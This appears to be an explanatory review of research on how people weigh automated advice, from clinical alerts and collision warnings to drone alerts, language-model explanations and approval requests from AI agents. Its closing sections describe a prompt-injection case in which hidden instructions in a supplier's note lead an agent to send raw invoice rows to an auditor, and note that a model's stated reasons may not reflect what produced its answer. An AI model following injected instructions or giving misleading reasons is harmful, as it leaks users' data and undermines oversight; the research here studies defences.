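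weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%, her weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved half of the way to the AI's estimate. In an experiment with pathology experts, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51. This does not show that they relied on the AI too much, because the average of two estimates is the best available answer when both are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. To find out whether the movement helped, we would need to compare how far people moved towards good advice and towards bad advice.

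If the AI is better than the doctor, being drawn towards its opinion should help on average. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial on diagnosis, partly supports this. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 8 percentage points. However, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. These averages don't show how either group fared when the AI was wrong, which is when answering before seeing its opinion should protect clinicians most.

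Time pressure complicates the choice of order. Mastrianni and colleagues describe earlier experiments with non-experts. In one, by Rastogi and others, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less able to move away from wrong predictions. In another, by Cao and others, the advice came after a first answer, and people with less time were less likely to accept it. In both, hurried people stayed closer to whatever came first. The pathologists were different: time pressure increased the weight they gave to the AI, even though they had already made their own judgement.

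In a third experiment, by Swaroop and others, people under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, and their accuracy was similar. This favours giving the advice first in an emergency, provided the system is reliable and can produce a recommendation in time.

### What an override means

A doctor often triggers a medication alert by ordering a drug, so the alert arrives after a first judgement, and overriding it means sticking with that judgement. Hospitals and researchers count overrides because the software records them automatically. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates can exceed 90%. The usual worry is alert fatigue, in which people see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop paying attention to the important ones.

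But an override rate has the same weakness as an acceptance rate, because it combines correct rejections of alerts that were wrong for the patient with incorrect rejections of alerts that were right. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that override rates were among the most common measures. Only three of the reviews reported whether responses such as overrides were appropriate.

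Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* describes a study in six intensive care units, where two reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides to be appropriate. If doctors had followed all of those alerts, they would have corrected about 450 bad decisions but reversed about 2,000 good ones. Harmful drug reactions were more common after the inappropriate overrides, although an observational study can't show that the overrides caused the harm.

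In another hospital study, summarised by Healthcare Dive, doctors overrode nearly three quarters of medication alerts for inpatients, and 40% of the overrides were inappropriate. Most overrides were inappropriate when the alert suggested a different drug because of the patient's age or kidney function, but most were appropriate when it warned of a duplicate drug or an allergy. An overall override rate would not distinguish alerts that need more attention from alerts that the hospital should probably remove.

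Results also depend on how long researchers wait before they count a response. HealthExec's *High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* reports that doctors first overrode 400 of 487 alerts (82%), but changed or stopped 228 of the drugs concerned within 24 hours. They had accepted only 87 alerts, so at least 141 of these changes followed an override. Some doctors may have needed to check something before acting on the alert, and others may have changed the drug for an unrelated reason.

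*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners, addressed this problem by checking whether a correct new order followed a cancelled one within seven days.

Doctors who accept an alert do not always act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analyses an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, often because they wanted to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient. When they accepted the order that the alert had preselected, they signed it only about a third of the time, so a count of accepted alerts would have included many prescriptions that no patient received.

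Judging whether each of the doctor's responses was appropriate is better, but reviewers don't always agree. In the study HealthExec describes, they agreed on only 78% of the alerts before discussing their differences. Ray and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of appropriate responses over time and treating a lasting drop below an established baseline as the sign of alert fatigue.

### Testing the alerts themselves

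Controlled studies that change an alert and judge the resulting decisions are rarer than counts of overrides. A recent outpatient example, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, compares treatment of bacterial sinusitis before and after doctors could see an alert. In the first period, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it. In the second, the alert interrupted the doctor. The share of patients who received what the researchers judged to be the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%.

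Other changes over the same period could have contributed, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. However, the share of patients who received supportive care for their symptoms hardly changed (66% and 71%), which is evidence against a general improvement in treatment. Doctors typically acknowledged the alert in only seven seconds. Of the 58 times they bypassed it, 11 led to the best treatment and 47 did not, usually because the course was the wrong length.

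That study tested whether an alert should interrupt. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* comes closer to testing what an alert should contain. It reports a randomised trial in 28 primary care clinics that compared a software vendor's standard alert with a version designed for local needs. At a planned check partway through, the standard alert had not changed any prescriptions. Because the two versions came from different design processes and could differ in many ways, the trial can't show which part of a message matters.

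Designers can reduce overrides by making them almost impossible, but then the alert has to be right. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. One of the unfavorable results came from an alert that made it almost impossible for doctors to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

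## Warnings under a deadline: early or late, short or complete

A doctor can often form a first judgement before reading an alert, but a driver who is looking away from the road may have only two seconds to avoid a crash. Designers of warnings for such short deadlines face two trade-offs. An early warning leaves more time to act, but it is based on less data about the event, so the system will raise more false alarms. A fuller message gives the person more information, but it takes longer to deliver and can delay the next message.

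### What a second is worth

Suppose the dispatcher's vans have a collision warning system, and the vehicle ahead brakes 1,000 times while the driver is looking away. In 20 cases it stops hard, and in the rest it only slows a little, but at first the two kinds of braking look much alike. A system that warns at once might catch all 20 hard stops but also give 80 false warnings, so only one warning in five is true. A system that waits another second might catch all 20 with five false warnings, so four in five are true, but the driver then has a second less to brake.

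Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, measured what such a delay costs. Their system timed its warning by assuming how quickly the driver would react and how hard they would brake. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the warning distance in metres is

D = 1.5v + v²/(2a) + 2

where v is the speed in metres per second, 1.5 seconds is the assumed reaction time, a is the assumed braking and 2 metres is a safety margin. The early version assumed gentle braking (0.40 g, or 0.40 times the acceleration due to gravity) and the late version hard braking (0.75 g). At 35 mph they warn at 57 and 42 metres, a difference that the car covers in just under a second. Longer formulas handle a vehicle ahead that is still moving.

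The 120 drivers each made two trips in a moving simulator, and each trip ended with the car ahead braking suddenly. To distract them, a recorded voice asked them to press a button and count how often the digit 4 appeared in a rapid series. Pressing the button also made the car ahead brake, and other traffic discouraged them from steering around it. The early warning came on average 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, and the late one after 1.34 seconds.

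| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Average impact speed, counting no collision as zero | 0.9 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| Time until the driver released the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Very late reactions | 3 of 79 | 7 of 80 | 24 of 77 |

The late warning halved collisions even though it did not significantly change the average time at which drivers released the accelerator. The last row suggests why. Lee and colleagues sorted the events into six response patterns. In the slowest, drivers took about three seconds to release the accelerator, and 85% of these events ended in a collision. Many drivers had probably noticed the danger before the late warning sounded, so the warning mainly helped those who would otherwise have kept looking away.

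Neither warning made drivers brake harder, and changing the tone's volume in a later experiment had no systematic effect. Drivers benefited from starting sooner, which let them brake more gradually. Experience also helped, as collisions fell from 38% of first trips to 12.5% of second trips.

At these rates, the 20 hard stops in the invented example would cause about two collisions with the early warning and four or five with the late one. The price is 75 more false warnings, which could teach drivers to ignore the system. Suppose drivers respond to late warnings as they did in the experiment but ignore an extra share q of the early ones, and then crash as often as drivers with no warning. The early warning loses its advantage when

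8.8 + q(45.5 − 8.8) = 22.5

which gives q = 37%. The experiment can't show whether false warnings would have that much effect, because every warning was true and drivers experienced only three in about half an hour.

### How needless warnings change later responses

*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) compared four conditions: no warnings, only true warnings, and two systems in which just five of 17 warnings were true. Sixty-four people drove along a simulated city street for about 27 minutes, and half of them also had to search for phrases on a touch-screen.

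One of the inaccurate systems gave unnecessary warnings, which sounded when another vehicle did something that looked risky but turned out to be harmless, such as drifting towards the driver's lane. The other gave false warnings, which sounded 100 metres before or after such an event and so seemed random. Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary warnings and 35% of the false ones.

Unnecessary and false warnings also had opposite effects on how drivers responded to true warnings. In four situations that developed slowly enough for drivers to watch, those who had unnecessary warnings braked more often than any other group. Those who had false warnings slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 with unnecessary warnings, 3.3 with only true ones and 2.5 with false ones.

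Whether people keep responding to warnings therefore depends both on how many are true and on whether people can see what triggered the false ones. Most false alarms from an early collision warning should be understandable, because the vehicle ahead really did brake. The driver can look up and see the brake lights without needing an explanation from the system. That makes it less likely that drivers would come to ignore 37% of early warnings.

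But the drivers with unnecessary warnings also braked more at harmless events. Lees and Lee could not tell whether these drivers had become better at recognising hazards or just readier to brake. Each group had 16 people, enough to detect only large effects, and collisions were rare in every group. The groups did not differ significantly when a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive. Drivers might also tolerate unnecessary warnings less over months. A field test that Lees and Lee cite had about one warning per 100 miles.

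A perfectly accurate system also had a drawback. In the slowly developing situations, undistracted drivers who had it released the accelerator later than those with no system. Lees and Lee suspect that these drivers were waiting for the warning. Distracted drivers released the accelerator sooner with any of the warning systems than without one.

### Asking a driver to take over

Some cars can drive themselves in limited conditions and issue a takeover request when they reach a situation they can't handle. The request's lead time is how long the driver has before they must be in control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that drivers took over in 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

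A longer lead time helps only if drivers use it well, and faster reactions are not always better. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Sanghavi and others in which drivers reacted fastest with a lead time of three seconds but most safely with seven. Another study it cites found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that reaction time only weakly predicts how well people control the car after taking over. In a study with 41 drivers, they used a model that updates its estimate of the driver's perception and delay from the first steering and pedal movements. It predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than a model that did not adapt, which could give the car time to help.

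Adding a reason to the request uses some of the lead time. If "take over" takes one second to say and a version that explains the roadworks ahead takes four, a driver with seven seconds has six left after the short message and three after the long one. If she starts to act before the long message ends, the reason may come too late to guide her first move.

The effect of the extra words also depends on what they describe. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites earlier evidence that indicating the required action makes takeovers faster, while describing the hazard improves drivers' awareness of the situation. When a driver has only three seconds to respond, an alert that says "brake" is probably more useful than one that says "roadworks".

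An alert can save time by giving the reason only if the driver asks. Taylor, Wang and Jeon tested this with 30 people in a driving simulator (*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, 2023). Each person drove with two voice agents. One described the upcoming event and the car's intention, then gave its reasons on request, while the other gave everything at once. The agents' information was always accurate for some drivers and accurate 67% of the time for the others.

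Drivers found the on-demand agent more natural and thought it responded faster. They took over sooner when the information was reliable, whichever agent they had. They also complied with requests more often when the information was reliable, but only with the on-demand agent. Perhaps the other agent persuaded people to comply even when it was often wrong because it gave its reasons straight away, though with so few drivers the difference between agents could be due to chance. Taylor and colleagues measured compliance as a sign of trust, so a higher rate doesn't show that drivers made better decisions.

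In a 2015 study by Mourant and others of a collision avoidance system, longer spoken messages reportedly cancelled the benefit of high reliability. The evidence from aviation is similar. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators performed several tasks at once while an automated system took over some of the work. Displaying the system's state and reasons increased the pilots' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. The researchers recommend showing this information selectively or on request.

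### Leaving out what the listener knows

A long alert does more harm when another problem is waiting. Suppose three drones develop faults at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, and an operator must respond to each within six seconds of its onset. She hears one alert at a time and responds two seconds after it ends. "Drone 3, battery low" takes three seconds to say, while "battery low" takes 1.5.

| Fault begins | Deadline | Response after full alerts | Response after short alerts |
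|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 s | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| 1 s | 7 s | 8 s, too late | 5 s |
| 2 s | 8 s | 11 s, too late | 6.5 s |

If she works out the right drone from 90% of the short alerts, she handles an average of 2.7 faults in time instead of one. With only one fault, the full alert would be better, because she would have time for it and couldn't choose the wrong drone.

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested an assistant that shortens alerts according to what the listener already knows. Its planner builds on the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how people fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid. On hearing an utterance u, the listener judges how likely each meaning p is:

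L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

S(u | p) is the probability that the speaker would use words u to express meaning p, and P(p) is how likely that meaning seemed beforehand. ∝ means "is proportional to". The speaker prefers words with a high value of log L(p | u) − C(u), where C(u) is the effort of saying them.

Suppose "battery low" could refer to drone 2 or drone 3, and the speaker would be equally likely to say it of either. After a briefing, one operator thinks there is a 90% chance that drone 3 has the problem. Another has heard nothing and puts the chance at 50%. If the penalty for length is 0.3 for the short alert and 0.6 for the full one, the short alert scores −0.41 for the first operator and −0.99 for the second. The full alert scores −0.60 for both. The assistant should therefore say "battery low" to the first operator and name the drone to the second. The planner in the experiment makes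 this choice across a series of alerts, and also selects which problems to announce and when.

The 114 participants, recruited online, watched a grid of 24 changing numbers that showed six readings, such as battery level and altitude, for each of four drones. They had to click on any reading that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and included three or four such problems, with no colour or highlighting to mark them. Before each scene, a briefing covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. Everyone completed ten scenes with each kind of briefing.

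Fifty-six people had an assistant that named every problem in full, in order of onset, until it used up its speaking time, after which it could only beep. The other 58 had the planner. The two assistants spoke for about the same total time, but the planner gave 49 messages across the 20 scenes, while the other assistant gave 40.

| | Full alerts in order | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
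| Detected after the 30% briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Detected after the 75% briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems announced that the briefing had covered | 75.0% | 55.4% |
| Problems announced that the briefing had left out | 38.3% | 94.1% |
| Late problems announced | 0% | 83.2% |
| Late problems detected | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The gain in detection was significant overall and after the 30% briefing, but not after the 75% briefing. People with the planner also told real problems from harmless readings more reliably, and they were not significantly more inclined to click. After the 30% briefing, they typically responded about 0.55 seconds sooner. After the 75% briefing, the difference was only 0.05 seconds and could easily be due to chance.

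People understood the short alerts well. Their first click was right 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% expected from someone who used only the alert's words. By the end of the scene, they had found a correct reading after 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones.

That comparison slightly overstates how well the short alerts worked, because one of them could refer to several problems and finding any of them counted as success. When each problem is counted separately, people caught 97% of those named in full. They caught 89% when a short alert referred to one problem, 82% when it referred to two and 73% when it referred to three. Missing one of three problems may still be a good result if the alternative is to announce only one of them.

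Short alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average and full ones 2.8. After a short alert ended, people took 0.62 seconds longer to find the right reading than after a full one, presumably because they had to work out which drone it referred to. But they spent 1.15 seconds less listening, so they responded about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert. In more than a quarter of cases, with both kinds of alert, they found the right reading before the alert ended.

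The extra thinking did not noticeably increase workload. People with the planner rated the task no more mentally demanding or frustrating than the other group did, and they found their assistant helpful in 93% of scenes, compared with 84%. One participant complained that partial answers slowed them down. People with the planner also understood the scene no better once it was over, which could matter if they had to brief a colleague taking over the shift.

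### Why the planner helped

The planner differed from the other assistant in what it announced, when, and how explicitly it named the problem. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of short wording from the effects of what was announced and when.

The results for late problems suggest that which problems the assistant announced, and when, mattered a great deal. Late problems were about a twelfth of the total, but the published counts imply that they account for half of the planner's extra detections. The other assistant had used up its speaking time before they arrived. An assistant that gave full alerts but kept some time in reserve might have produced much of the same gain. To test this, researchers would need to compare full and short wording with the same problems announced in the same order.

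The effect of the briefings supports the same conclusion. The planner's advantage was largest for people who had been told least, although the model had predicted that well-informed listeners would benefit most because they can fill in more of what the planner leaves out. The less-informed people had more to learn from the assistant, and the planner announced nearly all the problems missing from their briefings. With the other assistant, 30% of problems came with neither a briefing nor an alert, compared with 3% for the planner. People who already knew about most of the problems did fairly well with either assistant, so they had less room to improve.

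The planner also had the exact contents of each briefing, whereas a system in use would have to infer what the operator had noticed and remembered. If it wrongly inferred that she expected trouble with drone 3, it could leave out the drone's number and display only "battery low", and she might have to check four batteries to find the right one.

Every alert in the experiment was true, so the results don't show how well people reject false ones. The improvement in discrimination was only in telling critical readings from harmless ones. Short wording could make a false alert harder to dismiss. After a false "drone 3, battery low", the operator can check one number, but after a false "battery low" she has to check all four batteries before dismissing it.

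## Reasons written by language models and approval requests from AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, the reason a system gave came directly from its calculations or records. When the vehicle Recommender failed to account for a storm, for example, the storm symbol was missing from its graph. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates a reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason can be fluent and specific even when the answer is wrong.

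The stated reason also may not describe what produced the answer. Suppose the dispatcher's program uses a language model that sends van 12 north because it has mixed up two addresses. It could still give "flood on the south road" as its reason, because floods are a common cause of detours. If the road is in fact flooded, checking the reason will not reveal the address error.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used this flexibility to prepare an experiment. For each of 12 factual questions, they had ChatGPT write one paragraph explaining why the right answer was correct and another explaining why the wrong answer was correct. In a preliminary study, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Users have no reliable way to check this.

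### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight hard questions that had two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional assistant called Theta also answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column is calculated from the other two.

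| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

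Sources alone gave the best results here, but that depends on how often Theta was wrong. If Theta were right 90% of the time, and people agreed with its right and wrong answers as often as they did here, they would be correct on 69% of questions with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. At these rates of agreement, adding an explanation reduces total errors whenever Theta is right more than about 57% of the time, although people accept more of its wrong answers.

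Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source link, and overall people opened one on about a quarter of the questions that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may have been more likely both to open links and to get the answer right, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the study also led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas language models sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist.

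Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions could account for part of this gap. It still suggests that some people read explanations closely enough to find a mistake when the evidence for it is in the text.

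### When people can check the advice themselves

Explanations had a similar effect before language models commonly wrote them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Two experiments from 2026 tested written reasons on tasks where people had more material for judging the advice.

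In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person saw the photographs, specifications and asking prices of 16 cars, along with verdicts from the language model GPT-5.1, which were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw written reasons for the verdicts.

In the other experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open the two documents behind its verdict in the same window. One group saw only this, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

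The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices: no reasons | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 |
| Car prices: written reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 |
| Claims: no reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Claims: reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Claims: reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

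In decisions about car prices, written reasons significantly increased people's use of right advice but not of wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between these two effects, so the result does not show that reasons improved people's judgement. People made the right decision on about 65% of cars with reasons and 62% without, and in both cases they would have done better by always following the model.

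Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. This increased how often they followed correct advice from 70% to 75%, and wrong advice from 58% to 64%. Both increases occurred only when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Outside the laboratory, agreement between independent sources often does indicate accuracy, so relying on it may be reasonable. But these two verdicts came from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice.

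In the fact-checking task, the differences between the three groups were not significant. However, people who saw no written reasons were more likely to open every document (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with reasons). Their judgement was no better despite the extra reading, so the reasons may have saved people effort with little loss of accuracy.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence can keep written reasons from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but their experiment had no comparison group without the evidence. Participants also faced no penalty for asking for more research, which made it easy to turn down doubtful advice.

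People can also learn when to trust a model by finding out how often it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy over a small number of questions, but they learned the right answer each time. The dispatcher often won't get such feedback, because if she sends the van north, she may never find out whether it could have taken the south road.

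### Approval rates and detection rates

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, change files or send messages. Before acting, it may send the user an approval request, which is an alert that recommends an action, and wait for an answer. Claude Code, a programming agent from the company Anthropic, long asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", which is similar to alert fatigue in hospitals.

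Few studies measure how well people judge these requests; developers more often have figures on how many people approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But an approval rate has the same weakness as a hospital's override rate, as these invented cases of 1,000 requests show.

| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
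|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the harmful requests | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3% |
| Misses the one harmful request | 1 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

When only one request in 1,000 is harmful, catching it changes the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. Quick approval can be sensible if harm is rare enough. If a harmful command takes ten hours to repair and one command in 1,000 is harmful, approving without checking loses an average of 36 seconds per command, so a 20-second check that always catches the harmful command saves time. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the average loss is 3.6 seconds, and the check takes longer than it saves.

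Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic treats as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. They may, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure detection either.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%.

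The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked in this study, so we can't tell how well either distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. The decline over a session may overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

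### Fewer requests

If people stop reading approval requests after dozens of them, sending fewer might help. One method is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. But that figure doesn't measure whether people judge the remaining requests any better.

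*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

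One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten actions to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could allow each kind of action, ban it or have the assistant ask.

| | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
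|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Model decides which to pass on | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Participants didn't block more of the unrequested actions under either design that showed them fewer requests. The second group approved slightly more, even though seven of its ten requests went beyond the task, compared with seven of 18 for those who saw everything. Knowing this might have made them more suspicious, but they weren't told.

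People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so most rules only postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. People who objected strongly to a kind of action could also ban it, so those who still received requests about it may have been more permissive. That can't explain why this group blocked the fewest unrequested actions overall, because the total includes the bans. However, Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

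Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Of the people who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many travellers would welcome. Yan's measure shows whether people kept the assistant to its original task, but not whether they prevented harm.

A direct test of fatigue would give everyone the same harmful request but randomly vary how many harmless ones came before it.

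### Showing what an action will do

Some approval requests are hard to judge even when people read them carefully. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 reports about agents and files involved requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. In another 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval.

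Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what an approval request should include. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are permitted, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the report.

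The 80 participants each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. One group saw a short description of the action, and a second also saw its exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third also saw the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same information as the third, plus links between the relevant steps and a plain statement of the action's effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement didn't indicate whether the action broke that instruction.

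| | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

People became more cautious as the requests became more informative, but they also seem to have judged the requests better. If people with the short description had become cautious enough to approve only 24% of harmful requests, without judging the requests any better, they would have approved about 71% of harmless ones, not 86%.

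Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from adding information. Stating the effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, people who saw this statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than those with the log (95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved seven of 30 harmful requests.

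Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, probably a far higher share than most users see. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and people approve requests at the same rates as in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the statement of the effect would cut approvals of harmful requests from 55 to 24. It would also raise refusals of harmless requests from about 825 to 1,400 and add roughly 47 hours of total decision time. For each harmful action prevented, people would refuse about 19 more harmless requests and spend another hour and a half reading, which could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for renaming files.

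Hossain and colleagues base the statement on a separate record of what the agent did rather than on the agent's own account. Hidden instructions that mislead an agent could also make it write an innocent reason for its request. The approach works only if the record is complete and the program that interprets it detects the problem. In a separate test, that program detected 89% of 120 violations. Participants in the experiment saw only correct statements, so the results don't show what people do when a statement leaves out the danger.

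### Checking the finished work

Many agents work without interruption and leave the user to check the result, an approach that *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes as dominant. The check comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, but the user can examine the whole outcome instead of guessing it from one command.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily recognised faulty work when an automated check visibly failed, but when a defect caused no visible failure, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Many had checked the work, but in ways that couldn't reveal the defect.

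A better summary of the agent's work may make checking faster without making it more reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were more confident when they were wrong. In an earlier test of other displays, several people accepted wrong results because the agent's steps looked reasonable.
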